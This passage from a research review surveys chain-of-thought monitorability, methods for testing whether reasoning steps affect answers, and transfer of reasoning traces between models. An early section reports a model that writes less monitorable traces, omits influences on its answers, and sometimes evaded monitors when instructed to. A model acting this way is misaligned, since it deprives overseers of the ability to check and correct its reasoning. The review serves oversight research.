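OpenAI scores the monitor with g-mean², the share of positive cases it flags multiplied by the share of negative cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of cases at random scores about 0.25. METR's detector would score about 0.96, although its task was different.

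### What developers reported in 2026

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) called traces a fragile window into a model's reasoning. The Forum, a joint body of AI developers, recommended standard measures of monitorability and said developers should consider them when deciding whether to deploy a model.

By September, OpenAI was reporting that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its traces (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI still calls preserving monitorability a core research goal, but it also wants ways of checking models that don't depend on reading traces.

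The system card attributes most of the decline under ordinary conditions to shorter traces, some of them nearly empty. Monitors generally did better with longer traces, and the gap between the two models narrowed as trace length increased, though it did not close everywhere. In one set of health questions and one set of tests for destructive actions, the testers' change shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of the change. Those traces are plausible and probably easy to continue, but they leave out something that influenced the answer. On the health questions, Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did.

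Astra also has more control over its traces. OpenAI instructed models to write their traces in certain ways, such as using only lowercase letters. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9%, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text. This finding is consistent with the argument from necessity but does not resolve the objection about the notebook.

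The argument's scope depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra can solve mathematics problems about 30 minutes long without writing a trace, far beyond what earlier OpenAI models could do. The institute warned that the estimate may be too high because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

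OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, quoted in the commentary, writes that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". His colleague Tomek Korbak attributes Astra's decline to greater intelligence rather than to training pressure on its traces or a new architecture. According to the commentary, this is probably not the whole explanation, partly because Astra makes some use of recurrent depth, a design that lets a network do more computation before it writes anything. OpenAI considers the effect small so far. Either cause would mean that models need a trace only for harder tasks, so the argument from necessity would apply to fewer tasks.

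## Telling steps that affect the answer from steps that only look relevant

If a hard problem forces a model to use its trace as working memory, some of the text must affect the answer, but not necessarily every sentence. Long traces also contain restatements, repeated checks and leftovers from training that no longer do anything. Cutting a trace short shows roughly when the answer settled, but not which sentences settled it. To identify those sentences, researchers change one step at a time or look inside the network while the model writes. The distinction matters for transfer because a reader model may rely on a sentence that the writer never used.

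### Deleting one step at a time

The simplest test removes a single sentence, gives the writer the question and the remaining sentences, and asks for an answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran it on 16 models and up to six tasks, usually with several hundred questions per task. They calculate two figures:

necessity = steps whose removal changes the answer ÷ all steps
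sufficiency = steps that lead to the original answer when shown alone with the question ÷ all steps

Their overall score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency). If removing two of six steps changes the answer and one of the six is enough by itself, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28. They take a score near zero as a sign that the steps are decorative. The table gives necessity as a percentage for half of the models and a dash where they report no figure.

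| Model | Sentiment of reviews | Grade-school maths | News topics | Medicine | Common sense | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 8.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 6.3 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 1.4 | 39.0 | – | – | – |
| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4 | 15.7 | – | 48 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 91.3 | 83.1 | – | – | – |
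| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4 | 88.7 | 75.5 | 73.2 | 69.3 | 66.9 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 87.5 | 74–88 | 24.4 | 74–88 | 74–88 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most models write decorative steps and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks best explains the exceptions. They also describe a middle case, scaffolding, in which a model needs to write steps but doesn't need the specific ones it wrote. They put Kimi-K2.5 in this category. It solved 96% of the mathematics problems with a trace and 2% without one, yet removing a step changed only 1.4% of its answers.

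A flaw in the procedure could produce low figures by itself. In the medical example, the last of eleven steps names the diagnosis and gives the answer as B. Deleting the third step leaves that last sentence in place, so the model can copy the letter. The counting trace has the same problem, because deleting "Multiples of 5: 20" leaves "33 + 20 − 6 = 47", which contains both the missing number and the answer. The sufficiency test also keeps the question in the prompt, so a model that can classify a review from its text alone will score nearly 100% whatever sentence accompanies the review.

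Some of the high figures look unreliable too. Given a review and one sentence of its own trace, o4-mini repeated its original answer only 1.6% of the time, although with two options, random guessing would do so about 50% of the time. Missing or unreadable replies would explain this, and they would also inflate o4-mini's necessity. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy of 3% on the same task without a trace is suspicious for the same reason. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompts to rule out a formatting problem, but 3% is still far below chance. In the news task, their program did misread Claude's answers, and correcting the error cut Claude's necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

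The training explanation is also doubtful. DeepSeek-R1-32B is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's outputs, without a reinforcement learning stage of its own, and xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode.

A smaller experiment with artificial reviews is more convincing. When a review contained one clear cue, necessity was 3–18% for Claude Opus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. When it contained conflicting cues, such as "terrible acting but beautiful story", necessity rose to 28–35%. A fourth model, MiniMax-M2.5, changed its answer almost every time in both conditions. So necessity may be low partly because the question is easy and any one of several sentences is enough to answer it.

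### When a removable step is not decorative

Suppose the trace for the counting problem contains two steps, neither of which states the total:

- "There are 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5 and 6 multiples of both."
- "Each block of 15 numbers contains 7, which makes 42 up to 90, and there are 5 more up to 100."

Either step is enough to reach 47. The table gives made-up but plausible probabilities that each of two writers answers 47. One writer works from its text, and the other had already recalled the answer.

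| Text left in the trace | Writer that uses its steps | Writer that recalled 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps | 98% | 98% |
| First step only | 97% | 98% |
| Second step only | 97% | 98% |
| Neither step | 20% | 98% |

Deleting either step alone changes almost nothing for either writer, so both writers get a necessity of about 0 and a sufficiency of about 100%. Deleting both steps reveals the difference between the writers. In a longer trace, it is hard to know which steps to delete together. Ten steps have 1,024 possible combinations, so researchers have to identify which steps carry the same information.

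Basu and Chakraborty reply to this objection with a bound, but they misapply it. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to its answer, removing a step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity is at most 1/k. They conclude that GPT-5.4, with a necessity of 0.1% on sentiment, would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But if necessity ≤ 1/k, then k ≤ 1/necessity, so 1,000 is the largest possible number of routes, not the smallest. In the example above, two routes are enough to bring necessity to zero.

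A step may also be a check. If the writer recounts the multiples of 5 and gets 20 again, removing the recount leaves the answer at 47. If the first count had been 19, the recount would have changed the answer. A fair test therefore plants an error before the check and compares how often the writer corrects the error with and without the check.

The writer may instead work out the missing step again, as Angdembay and colleagues suggested. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues proposed the True Thinking Score, which addresses part of this problem. As Basu and Chakraborty describe it, the score averages a step's effect across two conditions, one with the rest of the trace intact and one with it disturbed. In the example, the second step would have almost no effect while the first was intact, but a large effect once the first was damaged.

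### Resampling from a sentence onward

Deletion produces a text that the model might never have written. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, have the model write new continuations instead. They studied 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences, from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. The traces came from ten hard mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. For every sentence, they did the following:

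1. Keep the text before the sentence and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
2. Do the same with the sentence included.
3. From the first group, keep only the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning.
4. Compare the answers in the two groups.

The measure of importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two groups have the same distribution of answers and grows as they differ:

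importance = Σ p_without(a) · ln[p_without(a) / p_with(a)], summed over answers a

Suppose a model's reasoning includes the sentence "Some numbers are multiples of both, so I must subtract them." With this sentence, the model answers 47 in 90% of continuations and 53 in 10%, but it gives each answer half the time when a different sentence replaces it. The sentence's importance is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

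Bogdan and colleagues also forced an answer after each sentence and measured how much that sentence shifted it. Calculations mattered most by this measure, but sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt mattered more under resampling. One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The trace starts towards 20, counting four digits for each of the five sixes. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary. Reaching it depends largely on whether the model decides to go back to the first digit, since the calculation after that is routine.

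Resampling therefore shows which sentences steer a trace, but it can miss sentences the model uses. "Multiples of 5: 20" might score near zero because the model counts the multiples of 5 in almost every continuation, even though it needs the 20 to reach its answer. Removing an idea once tells us little if the model keeps bringing it back, so *Thought Branches* (2025) measures resilience, the number of times researchers must intervene to stop an idea from reappearing later in the trace. It then measures the idea's importance when the idea is absent from the whole trace.

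### Unlearning a step from the model's weights

Deleting a sentence from the trace leaves the corresponding knowledge in the model. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. For each sentence, they train a copy of the model to make that sentence's content words less probable, while keeping its output on sentences from other questions steady. They then have the copy answer the original question without a trace. If unlearning at least one sentence changes the answer, they count the trace as faithful.

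To check that they had not simply damaged the model, they asked each copy 20 other questions from the same dataset. On average, between 95% and 99.5% of those answers stayed the same, and general knowledge scores barely moved. Across four small models and four multiple-choice datasets, between 22% and 71% of traces contained a sentence whose unlearning changed the answer. A planted-mistake test on the same models and datasets gave 16% to 65%, and the unlearning figure was higher in 12 of the 16 comparisons.

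Some of the changes may be accidental. If unlearning a sentence alters 3% of unrelated answers and a trace has five sentences, the chance of at least one accidental change is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. Tutek and colleagues note that an unchanged answer may mean that unlearning failed to remove the knowledge, that the model has a second valid route to the answer, or that the trace is unfaithful. They therefore regard their figures as a lower bound.

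The test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, so it leaves out hard problems that the model needs a trace to solve. It can show that the trace includes knowledge on which the model's direct answer depends. This usefully complements deletion, which misses steps that the model doesn't use when it reads the trace but that still describe how it reached its answer. If the model merely recalled 47, it should still answer 47 after unlearning the 33 and the 20, as long as it still remembers the puzzle.

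### Finding the answer before it appears in the text

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for cases in which a model had settled on an answer but kept writing as if it had not. They compared three ways of predicting the writer's final choice from a prefix:

- a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity at every token so far
- a forced answer from the writer
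- a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sees only the text and may reply that there is no answer yet

A result is positive when the probe or the forced answer gives the model's final choice from a prefix of the reasoning, but the monitor finds no choice in the text of that prefix. The paper calls such reasoning performative.

On general-knowledge questions from MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measure how much faster the probe's accuracy rises through the trace than the monitor's. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on the general questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's reasoning looked partly performative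 on the harder questions too.

In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on the general questions, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction hardly moved. By contrast, on a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted an answer that would be right in Python 2. The prediction changed when the model noted the difference between the versions.

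Ending DeepSeek-R1's trace once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on the general questions and kept 97% of the original accuracy. This is good evidence that the model didn't need much of the later text to get those questions right. It doesn't show that the model ignored that text, because a check that found a mistake might have changed the answer. A probe may also pick up information in the network that the model isn't using. Part of the monitor's lag may come from the rules of the comparison, which let the monitor decline to answer.

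Boppana and colleagues report that moments of doubt, backtracking and sudden realisation occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but their figures show a weaker pattern. These moments made up 2.0% of steps in the traces with constant high confidence and 4.5% in the others. The researchers also found no consistent order between a shift in the probe's prediction and the sentence that expresses it. A "wait" is some evidence that the model was uncertain, but not a reliable sign of when its answer changed.

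### From shared concepts to causes

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, test whether a model uses the same internal concepts with and without a trace, and whether those concepts affect its answer. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond roughly to a recognisable concept. The researchers record the features at the point where the model answers directly and where it answers after its trace, find the ones active in both, and subtract them from the direct run. The result is

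Δp = probability of the answer before removal − probability after removal

A large drop after removing the shared features counts as evidence of faithfulness. Removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect, so the shared ones matter. But across five models with up to 9 billion parameters, the amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the drop. Traces with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than average to have an above-median drop. Some shared concepts affected the answer but never appeared in the trace.

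Even a large Δp doesn't rule out that the trace is a rationalisation. The researchers use only cases in which both runs end in the same answer, so the shared features may include ones that represent that answer. Removing those features would lower the answer's probability either way.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate a model's internal activity into words with the Jacobian lens. This tool estimates which words a given internal state makes the model more likely to write later. They compare pairs of traces for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, to find the words that best distinguish them at each layer of the network and each stage of the trace. A classifier then judges new traces by how strongly these words are present and how they change. Words tied to the question and to checking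 were more typical of faithful traces, and words for explaining and reporting of unfaithful ones.

The classifier's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful traces, was 0.749 for Qwen3 and 0.737 for Llama 3.1 across five datasets. The best alternative methods reached 0.655 and 0.644, and guessing would give 0.5. The classifier is clearly better at predicting the labels, but its predictions can only be as reliable as those labels, and the method doesn't test the predictions by changing the model. Researchers could use the classifier to choose which part of a trace to test by intervention.

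### Separating detours from unfaithfulness

A step that contributes nothing to the answer may still accurately record a detour in the model's reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) separates efficiency from faithfulness using a graph that connects each step to the earlier steps needed to derive it. Efficiency concerns how much of the model's dependence on earlier text goes into steps that lead to the answer. Faithfulness concerns whether the model depends on the steps its text presents as support or on something else in the trace.

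They measure dependence with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing improves the prediction of another. For a step A with stated support S and other earlier text O, given the question q:

faithful part = I(A; S | q)
unfaithful part = I(A; O | q, S)

As a simplified example, suppose the probability of 47 is 0.30 given only the question, 0.95 given the three counts that support it, and 0.98 given the whole trace. The three counts raise the log probability by ln(0.95/0.30), or 1.15, and the rest of the trace adds ln(0.98/0.95), or 0.03. Almost all of the answer's dependence on the trace is therefore on the counts presented as its support. If the model had also listed prime numbers for a paragraph and then dropped the idea, that paragraph would make the trace less efficient but not unfaithful.

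They find that unfaithfulness at the answer goes with greater uncertainty, while neither unfaithfulness nor inefficiency is consistently linked to correctness. But if the model recalled 47, it gives that answer a probability of about 0.98 with or without the trace, so both parts of their measure are zero. A low unfaithful part is therefore reassuring only if the faithful part is substantial.

### How far the measures agree

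The methods agree only loosely, even within one study. Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model from attending to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The results correlated with those from resampling at 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences close together, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers consider this substantial because the two methods capture different kinds of influence. Tutek and colleagues found that the effect of unlearning a step correlated at only 0.15 with people's ratings of how well the step supported the answer.

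Different tests can also rank a model differently. In Young's study, GPT-OSS-120B ranked second of 12 models at acknowledging hints, according to the stricter judge. In the deletion test, removing a step changed 0.3% of its answers on sentiment and 10.9% on mathematics. A model can acknowledge an outside influence and still write many steps that it doesn't need.

Even a single test can give different results depending on who scores it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, measured how far the scoring methods in his hint tests agreed on the same traces. The phrase search alone counted 74.4% as faithful, between the rates from Claude Sonnet 4 (69.7%) and from the phrase search followed by a panel (82.6%). He measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

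κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the professor hint, the panel method and Claude agreed on 56.5% of traces. The panel method counted 97.3% of traces as faithful and Claude counted 53.9%, so they would agree on 53.7% by chance, which makes κ only 0.06. The panel method called a trace faithful when Claude did not in 883 cases, and the reverse happened twice. For hints about an automatic grader, κ was 0.42. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by the panel method and seventh by Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B ranked ninth by the panel method and third by Claude.

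These disagreements concern hint acknowledgement, so they aren't evidence of how reliable the step tests are. The step tests avoid some of the problem because a program can often check whether an answer changed. But their results still depend on how researchers divide the trace into steps, what they replace a step with and how they extract the answer, as the misreading of Claude's news answers showed.

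### Which tests to combine

The most informative result is a predictable change. If an edit turns 20 into 21 and the answer moves from 47 to 48, the writer almost certainly used the number. If the answer merely changes, the edit may have confused the model. A good procedure would build on this:

1. Choose questions that the writer rarely answers correctly without a trace, and remove any sentence that already states the answer.
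2. Edit one step so that it implies a particular new answer. Let the writer continue, and read the continuation for open corrections.
3. If the answer stays the same, edit every step that carries the same information, and resample to see whether the original idea returns.
4. Use a probe to find out whether the answer was already decodable before the step.

If a step produces the predicted answer in the second stage, the writer used it. The case for calling a step filler is strongest when even the joint edit has no effect, the writer doesn't restore the idea, and the answer could be decoded beforehand. Steps that may be checking earlier work need the separate test with a planted error. When the writer can answer a question without a trace, unlearning is more informative than editing because it can show whether the trace describes knowledge the model relies on internally.

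None of the studies above ran this whole combination on the same traces. One obstacle is the amount of computation required. Resampling 100 times at each of 144 sentences takes 14,400 continuations for a single trace, whereas Basu and Chakraborty's test needs 2n + 3 short answers for a trace of n steps. It would make sense to select the doubtful steps with edits that take little computation, then resample only those steps. Another obstacle is access, since probes and unlearning require the model's weights, which outside researchers can't get for most commercial models.

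## What the second model takes from the trace

A reader model that reaches the right answer may have followed the writer's steps, copied an answer from the prefix, or solved the problem by itself. All three count as successful transfer, but only the first supports the claim that another model can continue the reasoning. Editing the prefix can help distinguish them, just as editing a trace shows how the writer used it.

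Take the counting problem again, and suppose a reader receives part of the derivation. The table shows how three idealised readers would answer.

| What the reader receives | Follows the steps | Copies any stated total | Solves the problem itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Probably wrong | Probably wrong | 47 |
| Correct steps, no total | 47 | Probably wrong | 47 |
| Correct steps and the total, 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
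| Steps with 21 in place of 20, no total | 48 | Probably wrong | 47 |
| Correct steps and a false total, 52 | 47 | 52 | 47 |

Real readers mix copying, following and solving. A complete and correct trace is the weakest test for telling these habits apart, because all three readers answer 47. The changed number distinguishes following from solving, and the false total reveals copying.

### Ten cuts through each trace

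*Reasoning that Travels* describes the most detailed attempt so far to separate these cases. The researchers gave traces from three writers to four weaker readers, on three kinds of problem:

- AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000
- MMLU-Pro, academic multiple-choice questions with up to ten options
- ZebraLogic, puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house and, for example, which phone each person owns, so that the answer is a whole grid

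The table gives each model's accuracy in percent when it works alone.

| Model | Role | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Writer | 84.4 | 81.2 | 96.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Writer | 76.7 | 83.2 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Writer | 70.0 | 75.6 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reader | 45.6 | 63.2 | 61.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Reader | 40.0 | 63.4 | 10.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reader | 36.7 | 62.0 | 24.6 |
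| Qwen3-0.6B | Reader | 15.6 | 40.7 | 8.1 |

They divided each trace into ten parts of similar length and gave the second model the first part, then the first two, and so on. They tested every prefix with forced answers and free continuation, ran each condition five times, and used the most common answer.

Readers nearly matched the writers when given the whole trace. The average gap was 0.17 percentage points on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic, where part of the gap seems to come from badly formatted answers. The results with shorter prefixes show that readers succeeded in different ways, which a test using only complete traces would have missed.

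When readers had to answer AIME problems immediately, their accuracy stayed low until late in the trace and then rose together. With Qwen3-4B as the writer, the four readers' accuracy curves almost coincided, although one reader solved 16% of the problems alone and another solved 46%. The rise followed the point where the correct answer first appeared in the trace. In runs where the writer was right and the reader was right at least once, the reader's first correct answer came at or after that point 94.5% of the time.

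Copying is the most natural explanation, but the second model might also have finished an almost complete calculation, since the last steps of a derivation and its result may fall in the same tenth of the trace. The researchers detected leakage by searching for the correct number anywhere in the trace. If the answer is 12 and a 12-sided polygon appears early in the trace, the search counts this as leakage. Such accidental matches would make the 94.5% too high.

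With free continuation, 88.1% of first successes on AIME came before the answer appeared. Accidental matches would make this figure too low, so copying cannot explain most of these successes. But the figure doesn't exclude problems that a reader could solve without a prefix, so the readers may have solved some by themselves.

On MMLU-Pro, when readers were forced to answer, 64.4% of first successes came before the writer had stated the answer. The readers already differed in accuracy with no prefix, and their ranking stayed roughly the same through much of the trace. This suggests that they relied heavily on their own knowledge.

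Luck probably helped too. A reader that guessed independently among ten options at each of ten cuts would be right at least once about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real guesses vary less between cuts, but first success is still a generous measure whenever the reader has some chance of being right unaided, including in free continuation on AIME. A stricter measure would require the reader to stay right at later cuts.

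ZebraLogic falls between the other two. Under forced answers, 40.1% of first successes came before the complete grid appeared, but readers had seen 82.8% of its entries on average by their first success. They may then have filled in the rest by elimination. For example, if three people live in three houses and the trace has placed two of them, the third must live in the remaining house. With free continuation, 77.1% of first successes came before the complete grid, and readers had seen only 37.7% of the entries. Three of the four readers solve at most a quarter of these puzzles alone, so many of these successes probably did depend on the prefix.

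### What a useful early prefix contains

The researchers then found 494 AIME cases in which the reader failed without a prefix but succeeded by free continuation from a prefix that ended before the answer appeared. Based on their unaided accuracies, the readers would fail without a prefix in about 700 of the 1,080 combinations of the twelve pairs and 90 problems. Prefixes therefore often helped before they contained the answer, even if some of the successes were lucky.

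A DeepSeek model labelled 235 of the 494 prefixes as giving an approach, 234 as giving part of a derivation, and 25 as mixed or unclear. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked.

One prefix gives an approach to a game in which players take turns removing one or four tokens. It includes the rule that a position is losing if every move from it leads to a winning position. The reader still has to work through small cases and notice that the losing positions are 0, 2, 5, 7, 10, 12 and so on.

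Another problem asks for whole numbers a, b and c, none of them negative, that add up to 300 and satisfy a longer equation. The prefix reduces that equation to

100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000

This is real progress, but it still lacks the best idea. Given a + b + c = 300, the equation is equivalent to (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0, so one of the numbers must be 100, which makes the solutions easy to count.

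In both examples the reader still has substantial work to do, so its success depends on its own ability as well as the prefix. The labels describe what the prefix contained, which may differ from what the reader used. For example, a reader might succeed because the prefix restated the problem clearly, without using the reduced equation.

Agreement between readers isn't conclusive either. The researchers tested a rule that stops the writer as soon as all the readers give the same answer. With four readers and forced answers on AIME, accuracy under this rule was 11.9 percentage points below the writer's own, so the readers often agreed on a wrong answer. Requiring the same agreement at two consecutive cuts removed the loss. It also raised the share of agreements that came after the correct answer had appeared, from 66.9% to 91.7%. Stable agreement was therefore reliable largely because the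 readers could all see the answer, which is a good reason to delete stated answers before measuring agreement, as Pal and colleagues do.

### When the reader is at fault

A reader can also fail when the prefix is good. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) tested 15 open-weight models on two skills a reader needs.

The first is recovery from a misleading insertion. Li and Goyal took problems that a model could solve, cut its trace at one of five points, and inserted the first fifth of a trace the same model had written for a different problem. They then let the model continue, and counted it as recovered if it returned to the original problem and solved it.

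The second skill is using a helpful prefix. The test used problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts. The model received between 20% and 80% of a trace from a stronger model (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B) and continued from there.

The table gives mathematics results, as percentages, for some of the models. The recovery column covers problems that all 15 models solved every time. The helpful-prefix column covers problems that were hard for all ten models in that test. The other five models had too few unsolved problems to be included.

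| Model | Average accuracy alone | Recovers from a misleading insertion | Succeeds with a helpful prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 54.1 | 81.4 | 8.7 |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 59.2 | 95.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 6.1 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 8.8 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 9.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | – |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | – |

The model that was best at solving problems alone was among the worst at recovering. On average, the 15 models recovered in 74.9% of cases in mathematics and 59.1% in coding. Insertions at the start reduced recovery the most. When Li and Goyal kept the model's own first paragraph, in which it usually restates the question, average recovery rose above 83.5% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B. Some failures therefore occurred because the model had lost track of the question, and had little to do with the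 quality of the reasoning.

This test measures whether a model detects off-topic text. A plausible mistake in solving the right problem, such as forgetting to subtract the overlap, may be harder to detect.

Models gained surprisingly little from helpful prefixes. No model solved more than 9.2% of the shared mathematics problems when given one. The average was 26.7% when each model had its own set of hard problems, but 18.6% of those prefixes already contained the correct answer. If all of the prefixes containing the answer had led to success, the other successes would make up 8.1% of all attempts, or about 10% of attempts without a visible answer. The true figure is probably higher, because Li and Goyal found that models often rejected a correct answer and pursued a wrong one. But a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts without a prefix has a success rate of about 12.5%, so some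 of these successes may not have depended on the prefix.

Early prefixes helped much more often in *Reasoning that Travels* than in Li and Goyal's study. The choice of problems is a likely reason. Li and Goyal kept only problems that the reader almost never solved, while *Reasoning that Travels* included many that were within or just beyond the reader's ability. It also gave each reader several attempts at each problem. A prefix may help most when the reader is already close to solving the problem.

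Li and Goyal also trained their own models, and the results suggest that a reader's skills depend partly on its training. Models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's traces recovered less well than those trained on traces from QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B, although all the training traces ended in correct answers. Reinforcement learning then improved recovery by 15.3 to 28.9 percentage points and the use of helpful prefixes by 8.3 to 8.7. A reader could therefore fail with a prefix before this training and succeed with the same prefix afterwards.

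### Which parts of a trace help

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, a study from Apple, measure how useful each part of a trace is to the model that wrote it. For a question x, a prefix p and the correct answer y*, they define

potential(p) = P(final answer = y* | x, p)

The potential measures transfer as the share of free continuations that reach the correct answer, except that the same model writes the prefix and continues it. The estimate uses 128 continuations. If 32 are right after one prefix and 96 are right after a slightly longer one, the potential rises from 0.25 to 0.75, so the added text resolved something that the model usually gets wrong.

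Some of these rises make sense to a person. The identity

n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)²

turns the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1 into 28² + 3 × 28 + 1, or 869. Someone stuck on that square root would need only this hint.

In one puzzling case, a woman walks 9 kilometres and stops at a coffee shop, and the solver has to work out her speed and the length of her stop from two different journeys. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained little when the prefix ended with her speed, which looks like the hard part to find, and much more when the prefix included the routine step of substituting the speed into an earlier equation. People may therefore be poor judges of which prefix will help a model. A prefix may also complete the part its writer finds hard but leave a part that the second model can't do.

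The potential also reveals lucky guesses. Qwen3-0.6B wrote at length about one problem without any rise in potential, then gave the correct answer, 80, although its own trace included a statement that the reasoning did not support it. On AIME 2024, the potential stayed low until very late in 20% of the analysed correct traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14% of those from Qwen2.5-7B and 0% of those from Qwen3-32B. Bachmann and colleagues link these late rises to guessing. A correct trace from a weak model may therefore contain no reasoning that a second model can follow. If the trace it receives includes the 80, the second model can still succeed by copying the answer.

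### Transfer within and across model families

If transfer works only between related models, it may depend on shared habits more than on good reasoning. Bachmann and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the beginnings of traces from its larger relative Qwen3-32B and from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The first 20% of a trace was enough to raise accuracy considerably. The Qwen traces helped more, but those from GPT-OSS-20B also helped, so the benefit did not require the models to be from the same family.

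In a second experiment, two Qwen2.5 models received parts of the tidy solutions that Qwen3-235B writes after it has finished reasoning. These helped too. Because each solution came after the reasoning, it may not have contributed to Qwen3-235B's answer at all. This supports the argument that text can transfer well whether or not the model that wrote it relied on it.

In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared Google's Gemma models with Meta's Llama models on 5,000 mathematics problems. They chose where to cut each trace based on the uncertainty of the model that wrote it rather than its length. Each token adds to a running total, with less probable tokens adding more, and the cuts fall at 25%, 50% and 75% of the final total. Long stretches of predictable text therefore add little to the total.

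The table shows the reader's accuracy in percent, with the change from its accuracy alone in brackets.

| Writer | Reader | Alone | 25% cut | 50% cut | 75% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-1B | 36.3 | 41.8 (+5.5) | 49.9 (+13.6) | 55.3 (+19.0) |
| Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8 | 43.6 (−4.2) | 53.2 (+5.5) | 63.8 (+16.0) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.8 | 42.2 (−5.6) | 46.3 (−1.5) | 50.1 (+2.3) |
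| Llama-3.1-70B | Gemma-3-1B | 36.3 | 36.2 (−0.1) | 38.5 (+2.2) | 42.0 (+5.7) |

These accuracies don't support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that family plays a decisive role. The related reader gained more when Gemma wrote the trace, but when Llama wrote it, the unrelated reader gained more at the two later cuts and lost less at the first. The more consistent pattern is that Gemma-3-1B benefited more than Llama-3.1-8B whichever model wrote the trace, perhaps because it started with lower accuracy and had more room to improve.

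The losses at the first cut also show that a prefix can do harm. The writers got 32% and 39% of the problems wrong, so some prefixes presumably gave the reader faulty reasoning to start from. Lu and colleagues also placed the prefix in the user's message, directly after the question, so the reader may have treated it as part of the question rather than as reasoning to continue.

In *CoT-X* (2025), researchers used four models from DeepSeek's R1 series and four from Alibaba's Qwen3 series as both writers and readers of traces. They tested all 64 pairs on 7,501 questions from Japanese medical licensing examinations. Transfer was stronger within each series than between them. Between the series, DeepSeek traces helped Qwen readers more than Qwen traces helped DeepSeek readers.

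Three features of the experiment make these results hard to interpret:

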